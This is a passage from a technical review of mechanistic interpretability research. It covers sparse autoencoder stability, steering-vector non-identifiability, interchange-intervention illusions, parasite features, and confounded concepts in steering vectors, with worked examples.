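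The paper breaks the intermediate features down into features of the largest SAE. For example, the "ab" feature at size 2,048 was 0.85 times the large SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction. This result fits the explanation, but the method treats the largest SAE's features as the true atoms, and a still larger SAE might split those too.

### How much the stability results conflict

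Seventy per cent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. The other 98% could differ completely between runs without changing the 70% figure. When Peng and colleagues compared SAEs of equal size, they found an overlap of 26% to 59%, close to the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose reported. That is high compared with a baseline of 1%, but lower than someone would expect if there were a single true list of features.

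The studies also differ in what they compared. Peng and colleagues matched only decoder directions, without requiring the encoders to agree, and they changed the size or the training data, while Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed. Embeddings of whole texts may also be easier to decompose than activations for single tokens inside a language model. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the residual stream next.

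Some of the apparent conflict comes from measuring shares instead of counts. In the example with √m, a larger dictionary has more guaranteed atoms, but they make up a smaller share of it, which fits the lower overlap between larger SAEs. Both studies found that common features tend to be more stable, though Paulo and Belrose saw many exceptions. The results are still in tension over code length, because Peng and colleagues recommend longer codes for large dictionaries, but longer codes reduced the overlap between seeds in Pythia.

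*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) examines what the unstable features contribute. Across several models and types of SAE, stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Each unstable feature had little effect on its own, and most responded to rare surface details of the text. In a synthetic model, different runs recovered the same small subspace but divided it into different features. With the circle of weekdays, for example, every run might find the plane that contains the circle, but the seed would determine where in the plane the features point. An editor could then rely on the plane but not on any one feature within it.

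### Why neurons are different

The residual stream has no natural coordinates. Apart from the rescaling that some architectures apply to each entry, one can rotate it, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and leave all outputs unchanged. The same is not true of neurons, the hidden units of a feed-forward block, which computes

W_out σ(W_in x)

where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each neuron separately. Suppose σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and two neurons receive the inputs (1, −1). ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating this by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the order matters, changing W_out cannot in general undo a rotation of the neurons. Paulo and Belrose note that one can still reorder the neurons and, with ReLU, scale a neuron's input up and its output down by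 the same factor, but identifiability treats such differences as harmless.

Neurons don't have to be estimated, so everyone who studies a given network starts from the same list. But a neuron may not represent a single concept. It could respond to a blend of sentiment and politeness, and training the language model again could produce different neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding because many respond to unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to store more features than it has neurons.

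In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper considers a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project at OpenAI had classed about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

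The 90% figure depends on how the auditor treats weak activations and what counts as one job. Cammarata describes neurons that start with one use and expand to related ones. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. That can reasonably count as one job if the goal is to understand the network, but not if the goal is to change only what the model says about the Titanic.

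In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's expert layers to zero, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also acknowledge that some neurons have unrelated uses. A pseudonymous follow-up, inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed to stay within that limit fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rose about twentyfold.

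Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, measured what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. Each neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the name "John" both when the text concerns the Gospel writer and when it concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper. Switching this neuron off could weaken two unrelated facts, even though its output has one meaning. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

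SAEs and neurons may suit different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that overlap everywhere would create too much noise, so networks compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream, where they need the space more, but not in the neurons. If so, analysts of the residual stream would still need a learned dictionary and face the problems of estimating one.

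### What stable features would settle for an editor

If every training run gave the same features, researchers in different laboratories could test the same edit and build on each other's results. But a feature that appears in every run might still blend two concepts, such as politeness and agreement.

Concepts that form a hierarchy cause a subtler problem. Let z_p and z_d be the activations of "pet" and "dog", with directions a_p and a_d, and suppose "dog" is never active without "pet". Peng and colleagues point out that, for any λ of at least zero,

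z_p a_p + z_d a_d = (z_p + λz_d) a_p + z_d (a_d − λa_p)

In both descriptions the features are active on exactly the same texts, so the data can determine when "dog" is active without determining its direction. If the left side is the true description and an SAE learns the right side with λ = 0.5, adding the learned "dog" direction raises "dog" by 1 but lowers "pet" by 0.5. This spillover would occur even though the learned feature detects "dog" perfectly.

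Even finding the correct directions would not guarantee a selective edit, because later layers might use those directions together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, note that features have to share a residual stream with fewer dimensions than there are features. As a result, large weights can connect features that are never active together in ordinary text. An edit that activates a feature in an unusual context could affect other features through these weights, even if the feature had seemed independent.

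Nelson and colleagues ran one test of selectivity on their Pythia SAEs. They set features for one concept to zero and measured the effect on classifiers for that concept and for others, where a higher score means a more selective change. The TopK SAE scored 0.043. The version with the largest code overlap between runs scored 0.031, and the version with the smallest scored 0.044. On this model, the more reproducible features were not more selective, though zero may be a less natural "off" value when entries can be negative.

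## Does a successful intervention show where the model keeps a concept?

Even if adding a vector makes a model more polite, that vector may not be the model's own representation of politeness, because other vectors might have worked as well. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath use basic linear algebra to argue that such alternatives exist.

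Let h be the activation at the steered layer, with d entries, and let o be the logits, the scores that softmax turns into token probabilities. For a small steering strength α,

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the entries of h. The vectors v₀ with Jv₀ = 0 make up the null space of J. For any of them, J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v + v₀ steers the model exactly as v does, and so does v + βv₀ for every number β. If the logits depended only on the first two of three entries, for example, (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 50) would have the same effect despite pointing in very different directions. The null space has d − rank(J) dimensions, so the argument requires the rank to be smaller than d.

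Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they computed a difference of means v from 50 pairs of prompts and added it at a middle layer. They then steered with v plus a random vector perpendicular to it, and used classifiers to compare the outputs on 100 prompts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. With 100 independent scores per condition, chance alone would give about 0.11, so the extra vector had almost no detectable effect.

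They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which the activations vary most. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet Cohen's d stayed below 0.27.

### Is there really a null space?

J has one row per token and one column per activation entry. With about 50,000 tokens and a few thousand entries, its rank can equal d, which would leave no null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this but argue that the effective rank is much lower, at 57 to 63 out of 4,096 for Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 for Qwen. These figures come from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, so they measure where activations vary, while J describes what the later layers respond to. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that the two spaces coincide. Also, if each prompt contributed one activation, the covariance would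 have rank at most 199 in any model.

J also changes with the prompt, so a vector that has no effect on any prompt must lie in the null space of every prompt's J. Such a vector may not exist. If an activation had two entries, and one prompt's logits responded only to the first while another's responded only to the second, each prompt would have a null direction but they would share none. The paper argues that the null spaces overlap, but it doesn't measure the overlap. In a test across different topics and genres, Cohen's d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. The paper attributes this to the high variance of the classifier scores, but Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so a higher variance would make d smaller for the same difference in means.

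The perpendicular vector in the main test had length 1, and the paper doesn't give the length of v. If v had length 10, adding the perpendicular vector would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so we would expect nearly identical outputs. A separate test used perpendicular vectors as long as v and measured the logits directly. Adding these vectors moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the original steering had, whereas a vector in the null space would not have moved them at all.

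Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that these shifts were 27% to 53% smaller than those from random vectors of the same length. But they added the perpendicular vector to v, whereas they replaced v with the random vector. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to v, so replacing v with one of equal length changes the steering vector by about √2 times as much as adding the perpendicular vector does. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio of the shifts would therefore be about 1/√2, or 0.71. The five ratios for Qwen run from 0.67 to 0.73. The lower ratios for Llama are roughly what we would expect if its steering vectors move the logits more than random vectors do.

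The two sentiment vectors for Llama with a cosine of −0.54 differed in effect by a Cohen's d of 0.19. They might share an effect through a large null space, or neither might have changed sentiment much. Comparing the vectors with each other can't distinguish these explanations, and the paper reports no effect size for either vector against the unsteered model. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, and reversing it would make the cosine 0.54.

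*On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference abstract with the same argument, reports that adding a perpendicular vector to a steering vector preserves 95% to 100% of the steering effect. It also lists assumptions that could restore uniqueness, including sparsity and consistency across layers. The longer paper does not test those assumptions.

Steering vectors can fail to be unique even if J has no null space. Suppose a developer measures only sycophancy, as a single score t. To first order, steering changes t by αw·v, where w is the gradient of t with respect to the activation, so all vectors with the same w·v reduce sycophancy equally. These vectors fill a space of d − 1 dimensions. Unlike vectors that differ by a null direction, they can differ in their other effects on the output.

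### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, found vectors of this kind in Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They built a targeted vector from about 2,000 labelled pairs of sycophantic and honest answers and compared it with the Skeptic, Devil's Advocate and Judge role vectors from an existing library. Each role vector is the difference between the model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as the default assistant. Extracting these vectors required no sycophancy labels, though the researchers did use such labels to choose the steering strength.

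Kelkar and colleagues used 300 philosophical questions in which the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers. They measured the log probability of the answer that agrees with the user minus that of the other answer. On average, the role vectors reduced this difference by 68% as much as the targeted vector did on Gemma and 98% as much on Qwen. The role vectors' cosines with the targeted vector were below 0.17 in absolute value.

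The small overlap between the role vectors and the targeted vector cannot explain the result on Gemma, because it has the wrong sign. The targeted vector points towards sycophancy, and the role vectors have a small positive component along it or none, yet adding the role vectors reduces sycophancy. On Qwen the overlap has the right sign, but it is at most about 11% of the role vector's length.

The evidence is much stronger for Gemma than for Qwen. On Gemma, random vectors of the same length barely changed sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the random average. On Qwen, random vectors also reduced sycophancy, and the role vectors' effects were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The targeted vector did no better against its own random controls. Part of the 98% may therefore be an effect that any large disturbance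 would have on Qwen.

As Kelkar and colleagues warn, nearly perpendicular vectors may still act through the same later computation. But the experiment shows that, at least on Gemma, a very different vector can work almost as well as a successful one.

### Editing in the wrong place

The same problem affects claims about which layer or component holds a concept. Researchers often test such a claim by editing that layer or component and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) argues that this test alone does not show whether the edit had to be made there or whether editing elsewhere would have worked better.

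In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) tried to compare locations fairly by finding the best possible edit at each one, using methods adapted from training a whole model. In their example, the evidence for one location appeared strong, but the best edits at random locations could be as effective as training the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the behaviour is encoded at that location.

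### Swapping part of an activation

A more demanding test compares the network with a proposed algorithm. Suppose the algorithm for adding two-digit numbers uses a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. The carry is 1 for 27 + 64 and 0 for 18 + 11. If we run the algorithm on 27 + 64 but set the carry to 0, it returns 81 instead of 91.

An interchange intervention makes the corresponding change in the network. The experimenter runs the network on a source input, 18 + 11, and records the part of the activation that supposedly holds the carry. They then write this part into the activation for a base input, 27 + 64. If the network outputs 81, it matches the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. In causal abstraction, the theory behind the test, an algorithm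 is a simplified description of a network if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

The carry need not have neurons of its own, so researchers look for an alignment map φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates. They take the first coordinate of φ(h_source) and the remaining coordinates of φ(h_base), and convert the combination back with φ⁻¹. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, trains φ so that these swaps reproduce the algorithm's answers. It usually allows only rotations. Swapping one coordinate then means choosing a vector v of length 1 and computing

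h_new = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v

### A dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a swap can succeed along a direction that the network doesn't use. The direction is the sum of two vectors. The first distinguishes the source from the base but has no effect on the output. The second could change the output but is dormant, meaning that the activation along it is the same for both inputs. Because the inputs differ along the first vector, swapping along the sum also changes the activation along the second, and this changes the output.

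A small network that copies its input x has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x) and output weights (0, 2, 1), so its output is 2·0 + 1·x = x. The third unit carries x to the output, while the first is disconnected from the output and the second is dormant. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, replacing the base activation's component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 with the source's changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The third unit, which the network normally uses, still contains 1, even though the result makes it look as if v stored x.

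Makelov and colleagues found an apparent case in GPT-2. The model had to name the recipient of a gift. For example, if Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk, the model should answer "Mary". A direction in a feed-forward layer seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. Makelov and colleagues also showed that swapping activations along one direction is roughly equivalent to a simple weight edit that changes a fact. Such an edit can work by creating a new pathway, which would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not appear to store them.

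Makelov and colleagues propose dividing v into a part that the output weights ignore and a remainder, then swapping along the remainder alone. If the effect largely disappears, they suspect an illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this test to the third unit of the copying network. That unit obviously carries the signal, but it fails the test because swapping along the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

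Wu and colleagues note that the original implementation rescales the remainder to length 1, and they expect this to strengthen their objection. In this network, rescaling weakens it, as the outputs below show.

| Direction | Swap along the whole direction | Swap along the remainder | Swap along the rescaled remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illusory, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 5 | 2.6 | 5 |
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 5 | 1.8 | 5 |

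The third unit and the illusory direction both pass the test with rescaling, but without it the third unit looks more illusory than the illusory direction. The test can't distinguish them here because the output depends on a single combination of the hidden units, and both remainders point along that combination.

Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. Interchange intervention accuracy in the feed-forward layers was between 0% and 4.2%, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov's team had instead measured how far the swap shifted the relative scores of the two names. More generally, Wu's team argue that the directions along which activations vary will rarely be perpendicular to those that later weights ignore, so they see the effect as ordinary in distributed representations. That is a fair objection to the safeguard, but in the copying network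 the swap still produced the right output without changing the unit that carries the signal.

Makelov and colleagues still accept some of these interventions. In the same name task, they found a direction that further experiments on the mechanism also supported. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

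In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted how many explanations could pass the usual tests. They trained a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, subnetworks that give the right answers on their own, and found 85 perfect ones. They then assigned logic gates such as AND and OR to the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 assignments per circuit that were consistent with the activations. Next, they took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

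As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two sets of neurons as two explanations, so these totals include some explanations that share an algorithm. The networks are also tiny and the tasks trivial. But both algorithms passed with perfect accuracy, so a perfect score for one algorithm does not rule out another.

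Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, respond by asking the easier question of whether two models use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They create variants of each model by altering components that don't matter for the task, then check whether the variants' activations are as similar across the two models as within each one. Among 600 small transformers with known algorithms, the method separated those that sort a list from those that count its entries. For language models, however, it relies on earlier circuit analyses to determine which components don't matter, and Méloux's team showed that circuits need not be unique.

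### Alignment maps that fit any algorithm

Rotations cannot isolate a concept that the network encodes along a curve, which is a reason to allow more flexible alignment maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves it. The theorem assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can
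- different inputs always produce different activations
- every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output
- the network has enough suitably ordered neurons for the algorithm's steps
- the network solves the task

The reason is that φ can act as a lookup table. Each activation is unique to its input, so the swapped coordinates determine which base and source the experimenter used. The inverse map can then send each combination to an activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires. The map therefore computes the algorithm's answer, and the network only needs to be able to produce each possible answer.

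Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that could not do the task, which the theorem does not cover. In one task, the correct answer is yes if the vectors match in both of two pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. With flexible maps, they reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. When the task was to complete sentences with the right name, they reached 100% on randomly initialised language models.

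These maps had low test accuracy when the training and test sentences used different names. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, coming close to perfect accuracy only as the language model learned the task. But restricting φ to linear maps assumes that the network encodes the concept linearly, which is often part of what the researcher wants to find out. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

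### Gender that controls the verb

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an algorithm that no competent English model should follow, which uses a singular verb after a masculine subject and a plural verb after a feminine one. Under this rule, "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first records gender, with −1 for masculine and +1 for feminine. The later layers use only the second to set the verb, producing "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. The activation is (−1, −1) for "the man" and (+1, −1) for "the woman", since both subjects are singular.

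An invertible linear map can read along one vector, r, and write along another, w, as long as r·w = 1. The swap becomes

h_new = h_base + (r·(h_source − h_base))w

Choose r = (1, 0), which reads gender, and w = (1, 1), which changes both coordinates.

| Base | Source | Activation after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Woman | (1, 1) | are |
| Woman | Man | (−1, −3) | is |

In both rows the verb follows the source's gender, as the absurd algorithm requires. The model never uses gender to choose a verb, so the connection comes from the map. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. A swap between two women would still leave "is" in place, contrary to the algorithm. The example therefore passes only a test of how swaps shift the odds of the two verbs, which is the kind of test they use for this task.

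The paper proves that suitable linear maps exist if one direction separates the inputs into two groups and another steers the output. The groups must be compact and far enough apart that the map can amplify the difference between them without amplifying the variation within each group too much. Unlike in Makelov's illusion, neither direction has to be disconnected or dormant. For example, a real model could use the gender direction to choose "he" or "she" and the number direction to choose a verb.

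Ordinary rotations had some effect on verbs in Pythia-1b, but a slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activation and then applies a linear map to two coordinates, worked much better. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues moved activations around the resulting plane, they found that the original sentences differed by gender along one diagonal, while the verb changed along the other. For the subject's number, which is a genuine feature, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced their own verbs.

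The carry in two-digit addition is a more worrying case, because researchers had proposed it as a real step in the model's computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations could not isolate the carry but the more flexible map could, and swaps changed the answer by 10 as predicted. Two further results suggest that this feature is parasitic. The same method could make the carry change the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. Removing the two-dimensional plane from the activation also lowered the model's accuracy on additions only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at about 99.1%.

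The small loss is not conclusive, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing component. The model might also represent the carry in a nonlinear way that the method did not detect. But the model can do almost all of its additions without the plane that gave the experimenters such good control over the answer.

### When a developer can ignore the problem

A successful intervention supports the claim that a specific change to the activation has a specific effect on the output, at the strengths tested and on inputs like those tested. To claim that the model keeps the concept there, a researcher also needs to run tests that the claim could fail. Removing the direction should impair the behaviour, the result should extend to new words and topics, and the same procedure should fail on random directions, random locations and untrained networks.

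Someone who only wants to change the model's behaviour may not need the second claim. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view in which several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict or control the network. If two steering vectors gave the same logits for every prompt at every strength, a developer could use either one.

Vectors that match only on the target behaviour can have different side effects. Suppose sycophancy is h₁ + h₂ and politeness is h₂. Subtracting (1, 0) or (0, 1) lowers sycophancy by one unit, but only the second also lowers politeness. Having both options helps a developer who measures politeness and chooses between them on that basis. Kelkar and colleagues ran a small check for side effects on Qwen, using eight true and eight false factual claims. Under the Skeptic and Judge vectors, the model still gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, though they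 did not test its general abilities.

The difference between controlling a concept and locating it also matters when a developer wants to remove it. Editing the plane in Llama could change the model's answers to additions, but deleting the plane barely affected its ability to add. Similarly, a developer could delete a direction that made a model produce dangerous instructions without removing the mechanism the model normally uses to produce them.

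This also matters for monitoring. In the gender example, a monitor that used the swapped coordinate to predict the verb would be measuring the subject's gender. It would give the same value for "the woman" and "the women", although they take different verbs ("is" and "are").

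## Must concepts vary separately in the data before they can be edited separately?

A researcher who builds a steering vector chooses two sets of texts to compare, but rarely controls everything that differs between them. People who agree with someone also tend to be polite to them, so a set of agreeing texts will contain more politeness than a set of disagreeing ones. Agreement and politeness are then confounded, meaning they vary together in the data from which the researcher learns the vector.

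### How a correlation gets into the vector

Suppose agreement c₁ and politeness c₂ each equal +1 in half of the texts and −1 in the other half, and their correlation is r. Suppose also that the activation encodes them by addition:

h = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + terms unrelated to either concept

Among the texts that agree, the average value of c₂ is r, and among those that disagree it is −r. The difference of means is therefore

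w = (u₁ + ru₂) − (−u₁ − ru₂) = 2u₁ + 2ru₂

Turning an impolite text into a polite one moves the activation by 2u₂. If r = 0.8, w contains 1.6u₂, so subtracting w to reduce agreement also produces 80% of the shift from polite to impolite. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because the average converges to the same blend.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age vector for image generators, built from prompts about young women and old men. The vector changes a person's gender along with their age.

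In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) deliberately confounded concepts with topics. For each of ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, they built one vector from a balanced mix of topics and another from examples of which about 90% came from one topic. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score, which combines the strength of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Removing the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the vector still contained the concept's own direction.

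### Correlated concepts can still be separated

A correlation of 0.8 between the two concepts means they match in 90% of texts. Out of 1,000 texts, 450 would be agreeing and polite, 450 disagreeing and impolite, and 50 would fall into each of the two mixed groups. A researcher with labels for both concepts can compute the difference between agreeing and disagreeing texts separately for polite and impolite texts, then average the two differences. Politeness is constant within each comparison, so the average is 2u₁.

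The concepts therefore don't have to be independent, but some texts must have one without the other. Correlation makes the estimate less precise because it depends heavily on the 100 mixed texts. To match the precision possible with uncorrelated concepts, the researcher needs 1/(1 − r²), or about 2.8, times as many texts. If r = 1, the mixed groups are empty and no amount of data can separate the concepts. If the two differences remain unequal even with plenty of data, the concepts interact, and no single vector is right for both polite and impolite texts.

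Xenos and colleagues' method doesn't require labelling the topic. It keeps only the part of the vector that lies along directions in which the target examples vary more than examples of other concepts do. In the skewed experiment it scored 0.543, close to the result of deleting the topic direction by hand. But the filter can remove an unwanted property only if that property also varies among the other examples, so a property that appeared only with the target concept would remain.

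Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, found a confound of this kind in probes for truth. A language model asked whether its own answer is correct usually says yes when the answer is right and no when it is wrong. A contrast between right and wrong answers may therefore pick up the model's judgement instead of the answer's correctness. Lu sorted answers to mathematics and film questions into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the model endorsed it. Subtracting the average activation for wrong, rejected answers from the average for right, endorsed ones gives exactly the sum of a correctness direction and a self-judgement direction.

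In four models, the usual contrast tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected, so it followed the model's own judgement more than correctness. When Lu separated the two directions, the self-judgement direction learned on one subject also worked on the other in every model, while the correctness direction did worse than chance. Including all four groups (right and wrong answers, each either endorsed or rejected) therefore removed the confound within each subject, but did not produce a correctness direction that both subjects share. Lu studied only answers that the model judged with high confidence, and tested reading the directions but not steering with them.

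### Learning from the differences between texts

Labelling every concept that might be confounded with the target takes a lot of work. Sparse shift autoencoders (Joshi et al., ICML 2026) use pairs of texts instead of labels. The texts in a pair may differ in several unknown concepts, as long as they share others. For example, one text might describe a pretty pink round frame with a matte finish, and the other an ugly grey round frame with a metallic finish. These differ in attractiveness, colour and texture, but not in shape or object.

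If z = Ac, the difference between the two activations is

δz = A_V δc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts, V is the set of concepts that change in at least one pair, and A_V contains their directions. Everything that never changes within a pair cancels, so the method doesn't have to account for all the concepts in the language. A linear encoder turns δz into one number per concept in V, and a linear decoder rebuilds δz from those numbers. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the average number of nonzero entries at or below a limit, which the theorem sets to the true average number of changed concepts.

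The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

1. The activations encode concepts linearly.
2. The directions in A_V are linearly independent, so there can't be more changing concepts than activation entries.
3. The changes across all pairs span every dimension of the concept space.
4. For each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must between them change every other concept. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, so that two concepts don't always change in a fixed ratio.

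The first three give linear identifiability, so any solution with zero error has a decoder A_V L for some invertible matrix L. Sparsity then removes the mixing. Each recovered entry is a weighted sum of the true changes. Because those changes vary continuously, they almost never cancel, so the entry is nonzero whenever any concept with a nonzero weight in it changes. Since L is invertible, we can match each entry to a different concept that has a nonzero weight in it. Each entry is therefore nonzero at least as often as its matched concept changes.

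The limit on the average allows no extra nonzero entries, so each entry must be zero in every pair where its matched concept stays the same. The entry therefore can't give weight to any concept that changes in those pairs. By the fourth assumption, this rules out every concept except the matched one, so each entry tracks one concept, up to order and scale.

Suppose a third of the pairs change only politeness, a third change only agreement, and a third change both. The true description needs an average of 1.33 nonzero entries per pair. The sum and difference of the two concepts would also reconstruct every pair, but would need two entries for each. If the concepts changed together in 90% of pairs and separately in the rest, the true description would still be slightly sparser, averaging 1.9 entries instead of 2. If they always changed together, neither description would be sparser.

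Each column of the decoder is then a steering vector. It is a multiple of one concept's direction, so adding it to z gives the activation of a text in which only that concept has changed. The theorem by Rajendran and colleagues about chosen concepts gave only a way to read those concepts.

In practice, the method departs from the theorem in two ways. Joshi and colleagues suggest pairing texts at random, but two such texts will almost always differ at least slightly in politeness, agreement and every other concept that comes in degrees, which breaks the fourth assumption. During training, they also limit the sum of the entries' absolute values rather than the number of nonzero entries, because that number has no useful gradient. As with ordinary SAEs, limiting the sum can favour a blend when two concepts usually change together.

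### How well the method recovers concepts

Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the final layer of Gemma-2-2B. They matched each labelled concept to a learned entry and averaged the absolute correlations between the matched pairs, so a perfect score is 1. The table compares their autoencoder with the best of four ordinary SAEs and with a linear probe trained on the labels.

| Pairs | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary SAE | Probe with labels |
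|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Gender, language or both | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English to French or to German ("correlated") | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The correlated pairs were an easy case for the method, so its large lead on them doesn't show that it overcomes confounding. Each pair was meant to change English to either French or German, never both, so one nonzero entry was always enough. The difficult case for a developer is when two concepts nearly always change together. The lead also nearly vanished on Pythia-70M, a smaller model, where the scores were 0.71 and 0.70. On sycophancy, Pythia's ordinary SAE scored higher than the method, at 0.49 against 0.43.

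For refusal and sycophancy, labels helped far more than assuming sparse changes. Someone who already has labelled examples of a single behaviour has little reason not to use them, though a good probe is not necessarily a good steering vector.

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared each learned vector with the actual difference between texts in which only one concept changed. The vectors generally matched more closely when recovery scores were higher. A French vector learned from words for occupations also worked on household objects. But when the autoencoder had more entries than there were concepts, recovery on the word datasets fell from 0.99 to between 0.70 and 0.76, while the steering vectors improved. Joshi and colleagues do not claim that their method always beats ordinary SAEs, and they call for larger tests on harder tasks.

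Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, use a similar autoencoder to split existing steering vectors into components. They match each activation from the positive set with its nearest neighbour in the negative set and train the autoencoder on the differences. A vector meant to represent unsafe answers contained components related to refusing requests, and removing those components changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Their method has no identifiability guarantee, and they say they use "disentanglement" only in the loose sense of finding consistent, interpretable parts.

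### Sycophancy with praise and truth varied separately

Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements, and varied whether the user's claim was true and, independently, whether the response praised the user. Praise was therefore uncorrelated with agreement, so the term 2ru₂ disappears from the praise vector. They computed vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise by taking the mean activation at the end of responses with that behavior and subtracting the mean for all other responses.

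In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine had fallen to 0.07 by layer 25, but it rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2.

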